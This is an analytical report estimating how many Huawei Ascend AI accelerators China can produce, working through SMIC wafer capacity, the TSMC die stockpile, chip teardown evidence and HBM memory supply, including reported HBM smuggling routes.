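JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, against about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Only the SMIC figure includes packaging. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* splits the eight months into six for the wafer and two for packaging and assembly, and puts TSMC at 90 to 100 days for the wafer and 30 to 60 days for packaging. On these estimates, SMIC takes six months to make the wafer against about three at TSMC, and eight months against four to five for the whole chip.

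Lithography, the step that prints circuits onto the wafer with light, accounts for part of the delay. SMIC can't buy the newest machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so it has to print fine patterns with 193-nanometre light, exposing the same layer several times. Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that the newer light needs fewer steps, which leaves fewer chances for error. But 3DTested points out that TSMC's original 7-nanometre process also used 193-nanometre light and didn't take as long. It suggests that SMIC may have too few of the better machines or a generally less efficient factory.

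If SMIC started the same number of wafers every month, the delay would only move output to a later date, but it matters a great deal when capacity is growing. Patel and colleagues forecast 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Accelerators finished in 2027 come from wafers that SMIC starts between May 2026 and April 2027. If the forecasts are all year-end figures and capacity rises steadily between them, SMIC starts an average of about 58,000 wafers a month over that period. Multiplying 80,000 by twelve would therefore overstate the year's output by almost 40%.

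Epoch AI makes two similar adjustments for memory wafers. It treats capacity forecasts as year-end rates and allows five months from wafer to finished chip. Together these cut its estimate of what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM in 2026 to a quarter of the unadjusted figure. The five-month lag applies to memory wafers, so it shouldn't replace JP Morgan's eight-month lag in estimating how soon SMIC's logic wafers become accelerators.

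According to 3DTested, JP Morgan's forecasts count dies at the wafer stage, so some of the dies in its 2025 total would not reach customers as accelerators until 2026.

### Published capacity figures

Estimates of China's advanced capacity in 2025 differ by more than a factor of two, partly because they cover different companies and processes. Patel and colleagues' forecast covers only SMIC, at 7 nanometres and finer, and they call it conservative. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* cites two people who put China's output of relatively advanced chips at under 20,000 wafers, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. Tom's Hardware interprets these figures as monthly wafer starts on 7- and 5-nanometre-class processes. UDN cites a Wall Street Journal report of about 30,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025, but doesn't specify which processes count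 as advanced.

Tom's Hardware also gives a figure of 30,000 to 50,000 wafer starts a month in 2025 for a wider category, 22 nanometres and finer. China Daily (2025), a state newspaper, cites the investment bank Jefferies as saying that SMIC would reach nearly 50,000 wafers a month that year. The article doesn't name the processes either, but the number is a small part of SMIC's total, so it presumably refers to advanced wafers.

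| Source | Wafers per month | Companies | Processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 45,000 at end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 | SMIC | 7 nm and finer |
| Nikkei Asia | Under 20,000, around the start of 2026 | All Chinese makers | 7 nm and 5 nm class |
| Wall Street Journal, via UDN | About 30,000 in 2025 | All Chinese makers | "Advanced", not defined |
| Tom's Hardware | 30,000–50,000 in 2025, 50,000–60,000 or more in 2026 | Not stated | 22 nm and finer |
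| Jefferies, via China Daily | Nearly 50,000 in 2025 | SMIC | Not stated |

Nikkei Asia's figure is the lowest even though it covers every Chinese manufacturer. Part of the gap may be because it measures output, while Patel and colleagues estimate capacity at the end of a year of expansion, and a factory can have machines in place long before it runs them at full rate. Still, 45,000 wafers at 7 nanometres and finer looks high next to 30,000 to 50,000 for everything at 22 nanometres and finer, because it would leave few wafers for SMIC's less advanced lines. For wafers SMIC processed in 2025, the Wall Street Journal's 30,000 seems the safest central value, with a range of 20,000 to 45,000.

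The choice of monthly wafer count matters as much as the choice of yield. If 5% of wafers go to 665 mm² dies, 20,000 wafers a month give between 170,000 and 490,000 working dies a year, depending on the defect density, and 30,000 give between 260,000 and 740,000. The most optimistic case, with 45,000 wafers a month and few defects, gives more than six times as many dies as the most pessimistic one.

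The 2030 figures are plans. The Wall Street Journal reports a goal of more than 500,000 advanced wafers a month, while Nikkei Asia describes a plan to add 500,000 to existing capacity. Nikkei Asia also doubts that China can expand that much while export controls keep its factories from buying the best equipment.

### Working backwards from a claim

The same formulas can test a published die count by showing how many wafers it would take. 3DTested reports that JP Morgan expected Chinese factories to make 600,000 to 650,000 dies for Huawei in 2025, counted as if each were 700 mm². Patel and colleagues forecast nearly 2.5 million Ascend dies from SMIC in the same year. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei is aiming for about 750,000 of the 950PR in 2026, which would need about 1.9 million dies if 80% of packages work.

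| Claim | Wafers per month at 0.10 | Wafers per month at 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| JP Morgan, 2025 | 1,400 | 4,200 |
| Patel and colleagues, 2025 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 950PR target, 2026 | 1,600 | 3,100 |

JP Morgan's figure would require between 5% and 14% of 30,000 wafers a month, which is plausible. The forecast from Patel and colleagues would require between a sixth and a half. They also write that SMIC gives Ascend a relatively low percentage of its capacity, so their forecast requires yields near the better end of the range. The 950PR target would take fewer wafers because its die is smaller. SMIC could meet it with about a tenth of 30,000 wafers a month even at the higher defect density.

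Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month, but 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of 665 mm², including defective ones. They probably meant millions a year, which is how 3DTested restates the claim.

3DTested also attributes to SemiAnalysis a forecast of more than five million 910B dies in the last quarter of 2026, if SMIC gives Ascend half its output and fewer than half the dies work. Half of 60,000 wafers a month for three months is 90,000 wafers, or 7.2 million dies before defects. Five million working dies would need a yield of about 69%, which is higher than the forecast assumes.

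### SMIC's own numbers

SMIC reported capacity of about 1.12 million wafers a month at the end of September 2026, up from 1.02 million a year earlier, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. This is more than ten times any of the estimates of advanced capacity above for 2025 to 2027, because it covers every process SMIC runs. It is also measured in eight-inch (200 mm) equivalents. Advanced chips use 300 mm wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, so the total is equivalent to about 500,000 of those wafers a month.

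If Patel and colleagues are right about 2026, about 12% of SMIC's total capacity is advanced. That total grew by about 44,000 of the larger wafers in a year, and Patel and colleagues expected advanced capacity to grow by 15,000 during 2026. The reported growth is large enough to include an increase of that size, but SMIC could have reached the same total without adding any advanced capacity.

SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*) and at 97.3% in the third quarter (The Standard, *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*). These percentages average over all processes, so SMIC could be short of machines for 7-nanometre chips while machines for simpler chips are idle. According to Nikkei Asia, SMIC doesn't describe any of its plants as advanced.

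SMIC's statements about AI demand are no better a guide to how many logic dies it can make. In November 2026 its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed part of a record quarter to AI-related chips. Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* lists specialty memory, controllers and BCD chips (a type common in power supplies) as examples. AI servers need many of these parts, but none is an accelerator.

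SMIC's revenue puts a loose ceiling on its number of advanced wafers. The company earned $3.19 billion in the third quarter, 95.9% of it from wafers. Selling 60,000 advanced wafers a month at an illustrative $10,000 each would have brought in $1.8 billion, or 59% of wafer revenue. But The Standard reports that consumer electronics accounted for 40.6% of revenue, so advanced chips would have to make up practically everything else, including chips for cars and factories. Either the price or the number of wafers must be lower. At $5,000 a wafer, the share falls to a plausible 29%, so we can't rule out 60,000 wafers from the accounts without knowing the price.

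### Who else needs the wafers

Huawei's phones are the Ascends' most direct competitor for SMIC's wafers. Nikkei Asia reports that SMIC makes both the Kirin 9030 phone processor and the newest Ascends on N+3. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown that found the Kirin denser than earlier SMIC chips but well behind foreign rivals in efficiency.

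At the higher defect density, a wafer yields about 320 working phone processors of 137 mm² or 14 working dies for the 910C. Patel and colleagues think this is why SMIC has given Ascend so few wafers, since small phone chips make better business sense while yields are poor. Huawei ships tens of millions of phones, according to Epoch AI. Processors for 40 million phones a year, for example, would need about 10,000 wafers a month, a third of the Wall Street Journal's figure of 30,000. If Huawei gave up a tenth of those phones, that would free about 1,000 wafers a month, enough for about 170,000 working 910C dies a year at the same defect density.

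Other AI chip designers are waiting for SMIC too. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) call SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than the country's ability to design them. According to Nikkei Asia, central and local governments help decide how much capacity each designer receives. Huawei has the most support, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the server maker Sugon. Moore Threads and MetaX are among those with less.

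JP Morgan expected Cambricon's supply from SMIC to grow from 25,000–30,000 large chips in 2025 to 300,000–350,000 in 2026 and 450,000–480,000 in 2027. The 2025 figure looks too low, since Cambricon later reported making 127,673 units that year, though some of those were small chips and others may have contained dies from an earlier stock. Even so, the 2026 forecast is about two fifths of the 800,000–850,000 dies that JP Morgan expected for Huawei. Assuming that every AI wafer goes to Ascend therefore overstates Huawei's output, and leaving Cambricon out understates China's total.

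Zhao expects the wider industry to face a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028. If he is right, SMIC will find it harder to expand Ascend production by taking wafers from its other customers.

### Huawei's own factories

Huawei may eventually make some of its dies outside SMIC. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that a plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of that year and two more would open in 2026, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to triple AI chip output* (2025). Together, the three plants could exceed SMIC's existing capacity for AI chips. The report also said that SMIC planned to double its output of 7-nanometre processors in 2026. It did not specify who would own the new plants, and Huawei denied planning to manufacture chips itself.

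Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and operates such factories. Their strongest evidence is its spending on equipment. They estimate that Huawei bought $7.3 billion of chipmaking tools in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, after buying almost none two years earlier. Some of those tools went to SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei set up to copy foreign machines, so not all of the spending went into production lines.

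Nikkei Asia names two Huawei-linked companies in southern China. PengXinWei develops processes and runs pilot lines for Huawei. Dongguan Guangmao, founded in late 2023, aims to make chips finer than 10 nanometres. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, has also begun working on advanced chips, with some technical help from Huawei.

None of this shows that Huawei-linked plants are making accelerator dies in volume. In 2025, 3DTested thought Huawei's own plant was unlikely to be good enough for data-centre chips. Tom's Hardware was still reporting in 2026 that Huawei was adding two dedicated plants, and in August James called SMIC China's only 7-nanometre-class foundry. A new plant would also have early defects to fix, so its first wafers would yield fewer working dies than SMIC's.

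An estimate for 2025 or 2026 should therefore assume these plants produce nothing and treat any output from them as a possible addition. If they do start producing, their Ascend dies will count as domestic production, and SMIC will have more wafers for Cambricon and others. National capacity figures such as Nikkei Asia's already include Huawei-linked plants, so adding these plants to those figures would count their wafers twice. The clearest sign that they have started producing would be a teardown that finds an Ascend die made with a process unlike SMIC's or TSMC's.

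## Separating Chinese-made dies from the stockpile

Capacity estimates show how many dies SMIC could make. Analysts can also estimate SMIC's output from Huawei's sales, without guessing at foundry yields. They count the accelerators Huawei sold, work out how many logic dies went into them and subtract the ones that came from TSMC, which leaves the dies SMIC made. But outsiders don't know exactly how many TSMC dies Huawei received, or how many it has used.

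### The balance

The number of dies Huawei used follows from its sales:

dies used = (accelerators sold + growth in unsold accelerators) × dies per accelerator ÷ packaging yield

Dividing by the packaging yield adds back the dies that Huawei lost in failed packages. Unsold accelerators count because their dies have already left the stock. The next step removes the foreign dies:

SMIC dies used = dies used − (TSMC dies received − TSMC dies still in stock)

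Multiplying the result by the packaging yield and dividing by the number of dies per accelerator gives the number of accelerators with Chinese logic dies, which is domestic production. Comparing it with a wafer estimate takes one more term:

SMIC dies made = SMIC dies used + growth in the stock of unpackaged SMIC dies

That growth can be large, because SMIC can make dies faster than Huawei finds memory to package with them.

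### Huawei's dies in 2024 and 2025

Patel and colleagues estimate Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Most of the 2024 units were 910Bs, which have one die each. A first calculation can assume that all the 2024 units were 910Bs, that all the 2025 units were 910Cs, which have two dies each, and that Huawei had no unsold accelerators.

The calculation again uses a 75% packaging yield for the 910C, a figure that CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* attributes to industry sources. CSIS gives no figure for the 910B, so the first-pass estimate leaves out that chip's packaging losses.

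| Year | Accelerators sold | Dies inside them | Dies used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000 | 0.51 million | 0.51 million |
| 2025 | 805,000 | 1.61 million | 2.15 million |
| Both | 1,312,000 | 2.12 million | 2.65 million |

Patel and colleagues estimate that the stockpile held 2.9 million TSMC dies, enough to cover all of these sales with about 250,000 to spare. CSIS estimates 2.0 million, which would leave at least 650,000 for SMIC to supply. The sales figures are therefore compatible with SMIC having made none of the dies or about a quarter of them.

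Both sources give their stockpile estimates as "more than" a figure, and a stockpile of 2.9 million is consistent with both. The 2.0 million figure is therefore better treated as the low end than as a competing central estimate.

The 650,000 figure is a minimum because it assumes that Huawei had used every TSMC die by the end of 2025. Each unused die adds one to the number SMIC must have supplied. If 500,000 were left, SMIC must have supplied about 250,000 dies with the larger stockpile and 1.15 million with the smaller one.

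Converting dies into accelerators adds another uncertainty. If Huawei put all 650,000 SMIC dies into 910Cs, it made about 245,000 working accelerators from them, or 19% of the two-year total. If it used them for all the 910Bs first and put only the remainder into 910Cs, it made about 560,000, or 43%. SMIC's share of the dies is a quarter in both cases, so it is the safer number to quote.

### How the assumptions move the result

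The table below changes one assumption at a time. The last two columns show the minimum number of dies SMIC must have supplied over the two years.

| Assumption | Dies used | SMIC minimum, 2.0 million stockpile | SMIC minimum, 2.9 million stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 2.65 million | 0.65 million | 0 |
| 75% packaging yield for the 2024 chips too | 2.82 million | 0.82 million | 0 |
| 80% packaging yield for the 910C | 2.52 million | 0.52 million | 0 |
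| 152,000 of the 2025 chips were 910Bs | 2.40 million | 0.40 million | 0 |
| A tenth of the TSMC dies were unusable | 2.65 million | 0.85 million | 0.04 million |
| 200,000 more 910Cs finished but unsold | 3.19 million | 1.19 million | 0.29 million |
| Only 300,000 910Cs in 2025, plus 152,000 910Bs | 1.46 million | 0 | 0 |

Two simplifications in the first pass nearly cancel out. It treated every 2025 unit as a 910C, but Patel and colleagues count only 653,000 of them as 910Cs. The other 152,000 were presumably 910Bs, which need fewer dies. The first pass also left out the 910Bs that must have failed in packaging. Correcting the mix and applying the 75% yield to every chip gives 2.62 million dies, almost the same as the first pass. Some of the 2024 units were also 910Cs, and each 100,000 of them adds about 170,000 dies to the first-pass total.

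The assumption about unsold accelerators is the one most likely to make the larger stockpile insufficient. The table's figure of 200,000 is only an illustration, but there is some reason to expect unsold chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, describes Huawei as struggling to get its chips to customers for much of 2025.

In the same article, Bloomberg's sources expected Huawei to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, less than half of Patel and colleagues' 653,000. At that level, either stockpile would have been enough. Epoch AI's estimate is close to Patel and colleagues'. Its model assumes that Huawei made about 610,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs between late 2024 and the end of 2025. But Epoch AI takes some of its other inputs from SemiAnalysis, so this is weaker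 support than an independent estimate would be.

A two-year total also hides the timing of deliveries and sales. TSMC's deliveries continued into 2024, and a die that arrived that autumn couldn't have gone into an accelerator sold that spring. Huawei may have used some TSMC dies in 910Bs that it sold before 2024. Both possibilities raise the minimum estimate of SMIC's production.

### Checking the balance against SMIC's output

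Forecasts of SMIC's output also help test the stockpile estimates. According to 3DTested, JP Morgan forecast that Chinese foundries would make 600,000 to 650,000 dies for Huawei in 2025. A stockpile of 2.0 million plus this output almost exactly matches the 2.65 million dies used, which would leave Huawei with none at the end of the year. A stockpile of 2.9 million would leave 850,000 to 900,000 dies, or about five months' supply at the 2025 rate, which fits better with forecasts that the stockpile would last into 2026.

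Patel and colleagues' own forecast for SMIC gives a very different year-end stockpile. With the 2.5 million dies they expected from SMIC in 2025 and 2.9 million from TSMC, Huawei would have had about 2.75 million left after using 2.65 million, enough for a million working 910Cs. Patel and colleagues do expect many dies to go unused for lack of memory, but elsewhere in their analysis they estimate that Huawei would make only 1,175,000 accelerators in 2025 if it had enough memory for all its advanced logic dies. SMIC's 2.5 million dies alone would make almost 1.5 million before packaging losses. The two figures agree if about a fifth of the packages fail, although Patel and colleagues don't explain the difference.

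An analyst who relies on sales would put SMIC's 2025 output at a few hundred thousand dies, while Patel and colleagues forecast several times as many. Both figures can be right, because the forecast includes dies that Huawei never packaged.

### How a teardown identifies the foundry

Opening Huawei's chips can show which dies it used first, which can't be worked out by arithmetic. The clearest example of the method is a phone chip teardown in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). Their laboratory at SemiAnalysis compared Huawei's Kirin 9030, which SMIC makes on its N+3 process, with a cheap MediaTek processor that TSMC makes on N6, a process of similar density.

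The analysis began with the package and its markings. Part numbers showed that some of the phones contained Samsung memory and others CXMT memory. The CXMT package carried a date code for week 45 of 2025. X-ray scans gave the dimensions of the memory dies inside.

Analysts next examined the die shot, a photograph of the bare silicon that shows where the processor cores and other blocks sit and how large they are. By comparing it with photographs of earlier chips, they can identify whose design it is and which version. The layout alone doesn't establish who made the die, since a customer can take a similar design to more than one foundry.

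The foundry shows up at a much smaller scale. Ahmad and Wagner cut thin slices through the transistors and photographed them with an electron microscope. They then measured the repeating patterns:

- The standard cells, the small blocks of transistors from which designers build a chip, were 228 nanometres tall on N+3 and 240 on TSMC's N6. On SMIC's older N+2, they are 252.
- The gates, the parts that switch transistors on and off, were 57 nanometres apart on both N+3 and N6. Ahmad and Wagner call this a 9.5% shrink from N+2, which implies about 63 nanometres there.
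- SMIC places the electrical contact for the gate directly over the working part of the transistor, while TSMC's N6 places it to one side.

No single measurement is enough to tell where a die was made. Gate spacing, for example, would not distinguish N+3 from N6. TSMC also sells a second set of cells for faster circuits, so analysts have to compare cells of the same type. Ahmad and Wagner warn that some of their finest measurements come from only a handful of cuts, which makes the differences between processes more reliable than the exact values.

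For the 910B and 910C, the useful comparison is between SMIC's N+2 and TSMC's 7-nanometre process. TSMC developed N6 from its 7-nanometre process and kept the same basic spacings, so a TSMC-made Ascend die should look much more like N6 than like N+2.

This kind of measurement can settle disputes that specifications leave open. Before the Kirin 9030 was taken apart, observers guessed that SMIC had made it on a 5-nanometre process, a 6-nanometre process or an improved N+2. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process as N+3 from the chip's structure and dimensions.

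An X-ray or a careful measurement of the die might distinguish SMIC-made Ascend 910Bs from TSMC-made ones without slicing any silicon. 3DTested thinks that SMIC's version of the die is probably larger, at close to 700 mm², though nobody has confirmed this. If the difference is real, analysts could examine far more chips.

### What the 910C samples contained

TechInsights could compare the 910C with the 910B it had opened in 2024. It found TSMC dies and older Korean memory in the 910C. Bloomberg's full article on the results, which a forum user reposted as *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, adds that one sample had Samsung memory and another had SK Hynix memory, so Huawei was using both suppliers for the same product. Both Korean companies told Bloomberg that they comply with American rules and do no business with Huawei.

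TSMC's reply helps to date the dies. The company told Bloomberg that the 910C appeared to have been made with the die that TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, "not with a more recently manufactured die or more advanced technology". TSMC added that it had since stopped making and shipping that chip, and had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020.

This clears up the puzzle in GMX's account, in which TSMC dates the wafers to before September 2020. Bloomberg reports that TSMC stopped supplying Huawei directly at that point, but that the die stayed in production for longer. The design's history supports this. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei had to redesign the original Ascend 910 die for SMIC after losing access to TSMC, so leftovers from 2020 would be dies of the old design. The die in the 910B matched Sophgo's order, so if TSMC is right that the 910C uses the same die, the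 910C's dies very likely came through the intermediary too.

TSMC has an interest in saying that the die is old, and a teardown can't fully verify the claim. Dies made from the same masks look alike whether TSMC made them in 2023 or 2025. TSMC's production records could settle the question, but they aren't public.

Some press coverage claimed more than a teardown can show. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* treats the teardown results as confirmation that Huawei obtained TSMC dies for nearly three million Ascends. Opening a few accelerators shows who made their dies but not how many more dies Huawei has. Each 910C uses two dies, so 2.9 million dies are enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs, before packaging losses. Notebookcheck also assumes that all 653,000 of the 910Cs forecast for 2025 would contain TSMC dies, but Patel and colleagues say that their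 shipment figures include dies from both foundries.

### How far a few samples go

Bloomberg reports that TechInsights found foreign parts in "multiple" 910Cs but doesn't give the number. Suppose TechInsights opened five, chosen at random from all 910Cs, and found TSMC dies in every one. If a share p of all 910Cs contains TSMC dies, the chance of this result is p⁵. At p = 55% the chance is 5%, so the result would show with 95% confidence only that more than 55% of 910Cs have TSMC dies, and up to 45% could still have SMIC dies.

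| 910Cs opened, all with TSMC dies | Minimum share with TSMC dies (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

A mixed result would be even less precise. If three of five randomly chosen 910Cs had TSMC dies, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Measuring a share near one half to within ten percentage points takes a sample of about 100 chips, and a full teardown destroys each one.

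Teardown samples aren't random, because teardown companies open whatever chips they can get. Accelerators from one seller or server may come from the same production batch, in which case examining five reveals little more than examining one. TechInsights had its 910C by August 2025, so its results don't cover chips that Huawei packaged later. If Huawei used its TSMC dies first, nearly all early 910Cs would contain them, even if SMIC supplied the dies for most later ones.

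A random sample of accelerators could test the stockpile estimates. If Huawei had 2.0 million TSMC dies and the first-pass sales figures are right, at most 81% of the accelerators it sold in 2024 and 2025 could contain those dies. The chance that 15 accelerators picked at random from those two years would all have TSMC dies would then be under 5%, so that result would make a stockpile that small hard to believe.

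Sorting even a small sample of opened 910Cs by packaging date code could show when SMIC dies began to appear and whether they replaced TSMC's. The published Ascend results don't allow this yet. They are consistent with heavy use of the stockpile but don't show when that use ended.

### When the stockpile runs out

Three published estimates of how long the TSMC dies would last all appear to come from SemiAnalysis. Patel and colleagues wrote on 8 September 2025 that they expected the dies to run out within nine months, or by early June 2026. Bloomberg cites SemiAnalysis as estimating that Huawei had enough for the 910C through the end of 2025, and Notebookcheck gives summer 2026. Epoch AI separately models the stockpile as largely spent on 2025 production and exhausted during 2026.

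The June date makes sense only if Huawei mostly used TSMC dies and let SMIC's accumulate, or if SMIC made far fewer dies in 2025 than the 2.5 million that Patel and colleagues forecast. That forecast is larger than the 2.15 million dies that Huawei used that year in the first pass. If SMIC had met the forecast and Huawei had packaged those dies first, Huawei would have used almost none of the TSMC stockpile in 2025, and the stockpile would have lasted well beyond June.

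Huawei's total die use gives another estimate of SMIC's contribution. At its 2025 rate, Huawei would have used about 3.6 million dies between January 2024 and early June 2026. Subtracting the stockpile of 2.9 million leaves about 700,000 from SMIC. But memory shortages probably slowed 910C production in 2026. If Huawei made 910Cs at the rate Epoch AI expects for 2026, 430,000 a year, the total falls to about 3.2 million and SMIC's share to about 250,000.

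JP Morgan's figure of 600,000 to 650,000 dies for 2025 falls within this range. A reasonable working estimate is therefore that SMIC supplied 250,000 to 700,000 of the dies in the 910Bs and 910Cs that Huawei made up to mid-2026, or roughly 10% to 20%. This estimate assumes the larger stockpile and SemiAnalysis's run-out date. If the stockpile was only 2.0 million dies and ran out on the same date, SMIC would have supplied 1.2 to 1.6 million.

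### The chips of 2026

Huawei can't build the Ascend 950 from the stockpile, because the chip uses smaller logic dies with a new design, and the TSMC dies in stock can be used only in the 910B and 910C. So the subtraction applies only to these older models.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, of which 430,000 are 910Cs and 1.07 million are 950s. At a 75% packaging yield, the 910Cs need about 1.15 million dies. Adding these to the first-pass total brings the dies used in older models from 2024 to 2026 to 3.8 million. Assuming that Huawei has received no new TSMC dies, SMIC must have supplied at least 900,000 of them by the end of 2026 if the stockpile held 2.9 million dies, or at least 1.8 million if it held 2.0 million.

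Bloomberg's sources expected more 910Cs in 2026 than Epoch AI does. According to IEEE ComSoc, they expected 600,000, along with as many as 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line. With two dies per chip and a 75% yield, 600,000 910Cs need exactly 1.6 million dies. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the sources counted dies before packaging losses. Dividing 1.6 million by two would then give 800,000 910Cs and overstate the plan by a third.

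The 950s need about 2.7 million of the smaller dies if 80% of packages work. Epoch AI expects most to come from SMIC, but there appears to be no public teardown of a 950 to confirm this. The purported photograph of the 950PR doesn't show which foundry made its dies. The physical evidence for SMIC's N+3 process comes from the Kirin 9030, whose die is about 140 mm².

In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026), TechInsights doubts that N+3 can do the same for data-centre chips. It expects low yields on dies much larger than a phone processor's, because the process is new and SMIC lacks the best lithography machines. The 950's dies are nearly three times the size of the Kirin's, though much smaller than the 910C's. If TechInsights is right, Huawei will struggle to make a million 950s with SMIC dies alone.

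A teardown of a 950 would help show who made its dies. Cells 228 nanometres tall with contacts directly over the gates would point to SMIC's N+3, while TSMC's patterns would mean that Huawei had found another way to order from Taiwan. Opening a 910C from late 2026 would also help. If it contained TSMC dies, the stockpile was larger than 2.9 million, Huawei had used it more slowly than analysts thought, or new dies had arrived.

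## How memory limits the number of finished chips

Huawei can't sell a logic die on its own. Each 910C also needs eight 16 GB stacks of HBM, and dies without memory stay in storage. For any one model:

finished accelerators = packaging yield × the smaller of (logic dies ÷ dies per package) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per package)

Analysts have to do this calculation separately for each chip model, because the memory stacks aren't interchangeable. The HBM2E that Huawei stockpiled fits the 910C, but the 950DT needs larger and faster stacks.

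Estimates that ignore memory can be far too high. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that China would have enough logic dies for over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, but enough Chinese memory for only about 300,000. On their numbers, an estimate based on logic dies alone would be more than 16 times too high.

Other evidence points to a memory shortage. Patel and colleagues note that in the 2025 trade talks Beijing asked Washington to loosen the controls on HBM, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or lithography machines. In September 2026 Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers raised their chip prices by 20–50%. CNews' *Дерзкий новичок из Китая взялся за выпуск передовой памяти для ИИ-ускорителей* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, links the increases to the cost of scarce HBM. Neither fact is conclusive, because Beijing may have asked for what it thought it could get,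 and strong demand would raise prices even if memory were plentiful.

### The stock bought before the ban

CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that the December 2024 rule covers Samsung and SK Hynix as well as American companies, because the two Korean companies use American machines to make their memory. Chinese companies had anticipated the rule, and The Jakarta Post's *Chinese firms stockpile high end Samsung chips* reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups had been stockpiling Samsung HBM since early that year. According to Asia Times, China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024.

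Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung alone shipped 11.4 million stacks to China, 7 million of them in the month between the rule's announcement and its compliance deadline. Other suppliers and routes bring their total to 13 million. Epoch AI uses the same total to estimate how much of this memory Huawei still had at the start of 2026.

| Step | Calculation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese stock | 13 million stacks × 16 GB | 208 million GB |
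| Huawei's share | 80% of the stock | 166.4 million GB |
| Used in 910Bs | 300,000 × 64 GB ÷ 80% packaging yield | 24.0 million GB |
| Used in 910Cs | 610,000 × 128 GB ÷ 80% packaging yield | 97.6 million GB |
| Left for 2026 | 166.4 − 24.0 − 97.6 | 44.8 million GB |

The remaining memory is enough to start 350,000 910Cs, of which 280,000 would work.

This result is sensitive to its assumptions because it is a small difference between two large numbers. Huawei's share of the stock would have been enough for 1.04 million working 910Cs, and the chips it had already built had used enough memory for 760,000. If the stock was 10% smaller, the remainder would be 37% smaller. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

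| Assumption | 910Cs left to build in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's inputs | 280,000 |
| Huawei got 70% of the stock | 150,000 |
| Huawei got 90% of the stock | 410,000 |
| The stock was 11.4 million stacks | 150,000 |
| The stock was 10 million stacks | 40,000 |
| 75% of packages worked | 215,000 |
| Huawei had made only 300,000 910Cs by the end of 2025 | 590,000 |
| Huawei had made all the chips that Patel and colleagues count for 2024 and 2025 | about 60,000 |

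Nobody outside the companies knows Huawei's share. An 80% share leaves 2.6 million stacks for everyone else, enough to start 650,000 accelerators with four stacks each. Cambricon, the next-largest designer, made about 110,000 accelerators in 2025, so either other companies still had a lot of memory at the end of that year or Huawei's share was higher than 80%. Patel and colleagues write that Samsung's Chinese customers passed their stock on to Huawei, which suggests 80% is more likely too low than too high.

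Epoch AI subtracts only the chips that Huawei made from late 2024 onwards, but Chinese companies had been buying HBM since early 2024, and some of the 13 million stacks probably went into chips made that spring and summer. The last row of the table instead subtracts two full years of shipments and treats every 2024 unit as a 910B, which leaves almost no stacks. That fits Patel and colleagues' expectation that China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025.

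### Smuggled memory

The December 2024 rule bans exports of standalone HBM, but if the memory is already in a package with a processor, the rule judges the package by the processor's performance. In April 2025, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) alleged that two companies were using this gap to get memory into China. CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, allegedly supplied HBM2E to Faraday, a chip design services company. A packaging company then allegedly mounted the memory beside a cheap logic die, and Faraday shipped the packages to China, where buyers could melt the solder and remove the memory.

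The main public evidence Patel and colleagues cite is a jump in CoAsia's revenue just after the controls took effect. They write that the shipments were technically allowed, so "smuggling" may be too strong a word for the exports themselves. By September 2025 they believed the flow had stopped, because the companies' revenue had returned to normal.

The Information, an American news site, described a similar route in November 2026, based on interviews with smugglers, Huawei customers and others. According to Stan's summary in *HBM smuggling* (2026), one smuggler runs a company that designs processors too weak for any data centre. Packaging companies attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them, and the packages go through Hong Kong to the mainland, where workshops remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many stacks crack or warp on the way. The report adds to the evidence that the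 route exists but gives little indication of its size. Stan quotes TechRadar's criticism that the report contains no volumes, seizures, company names or failure rates.

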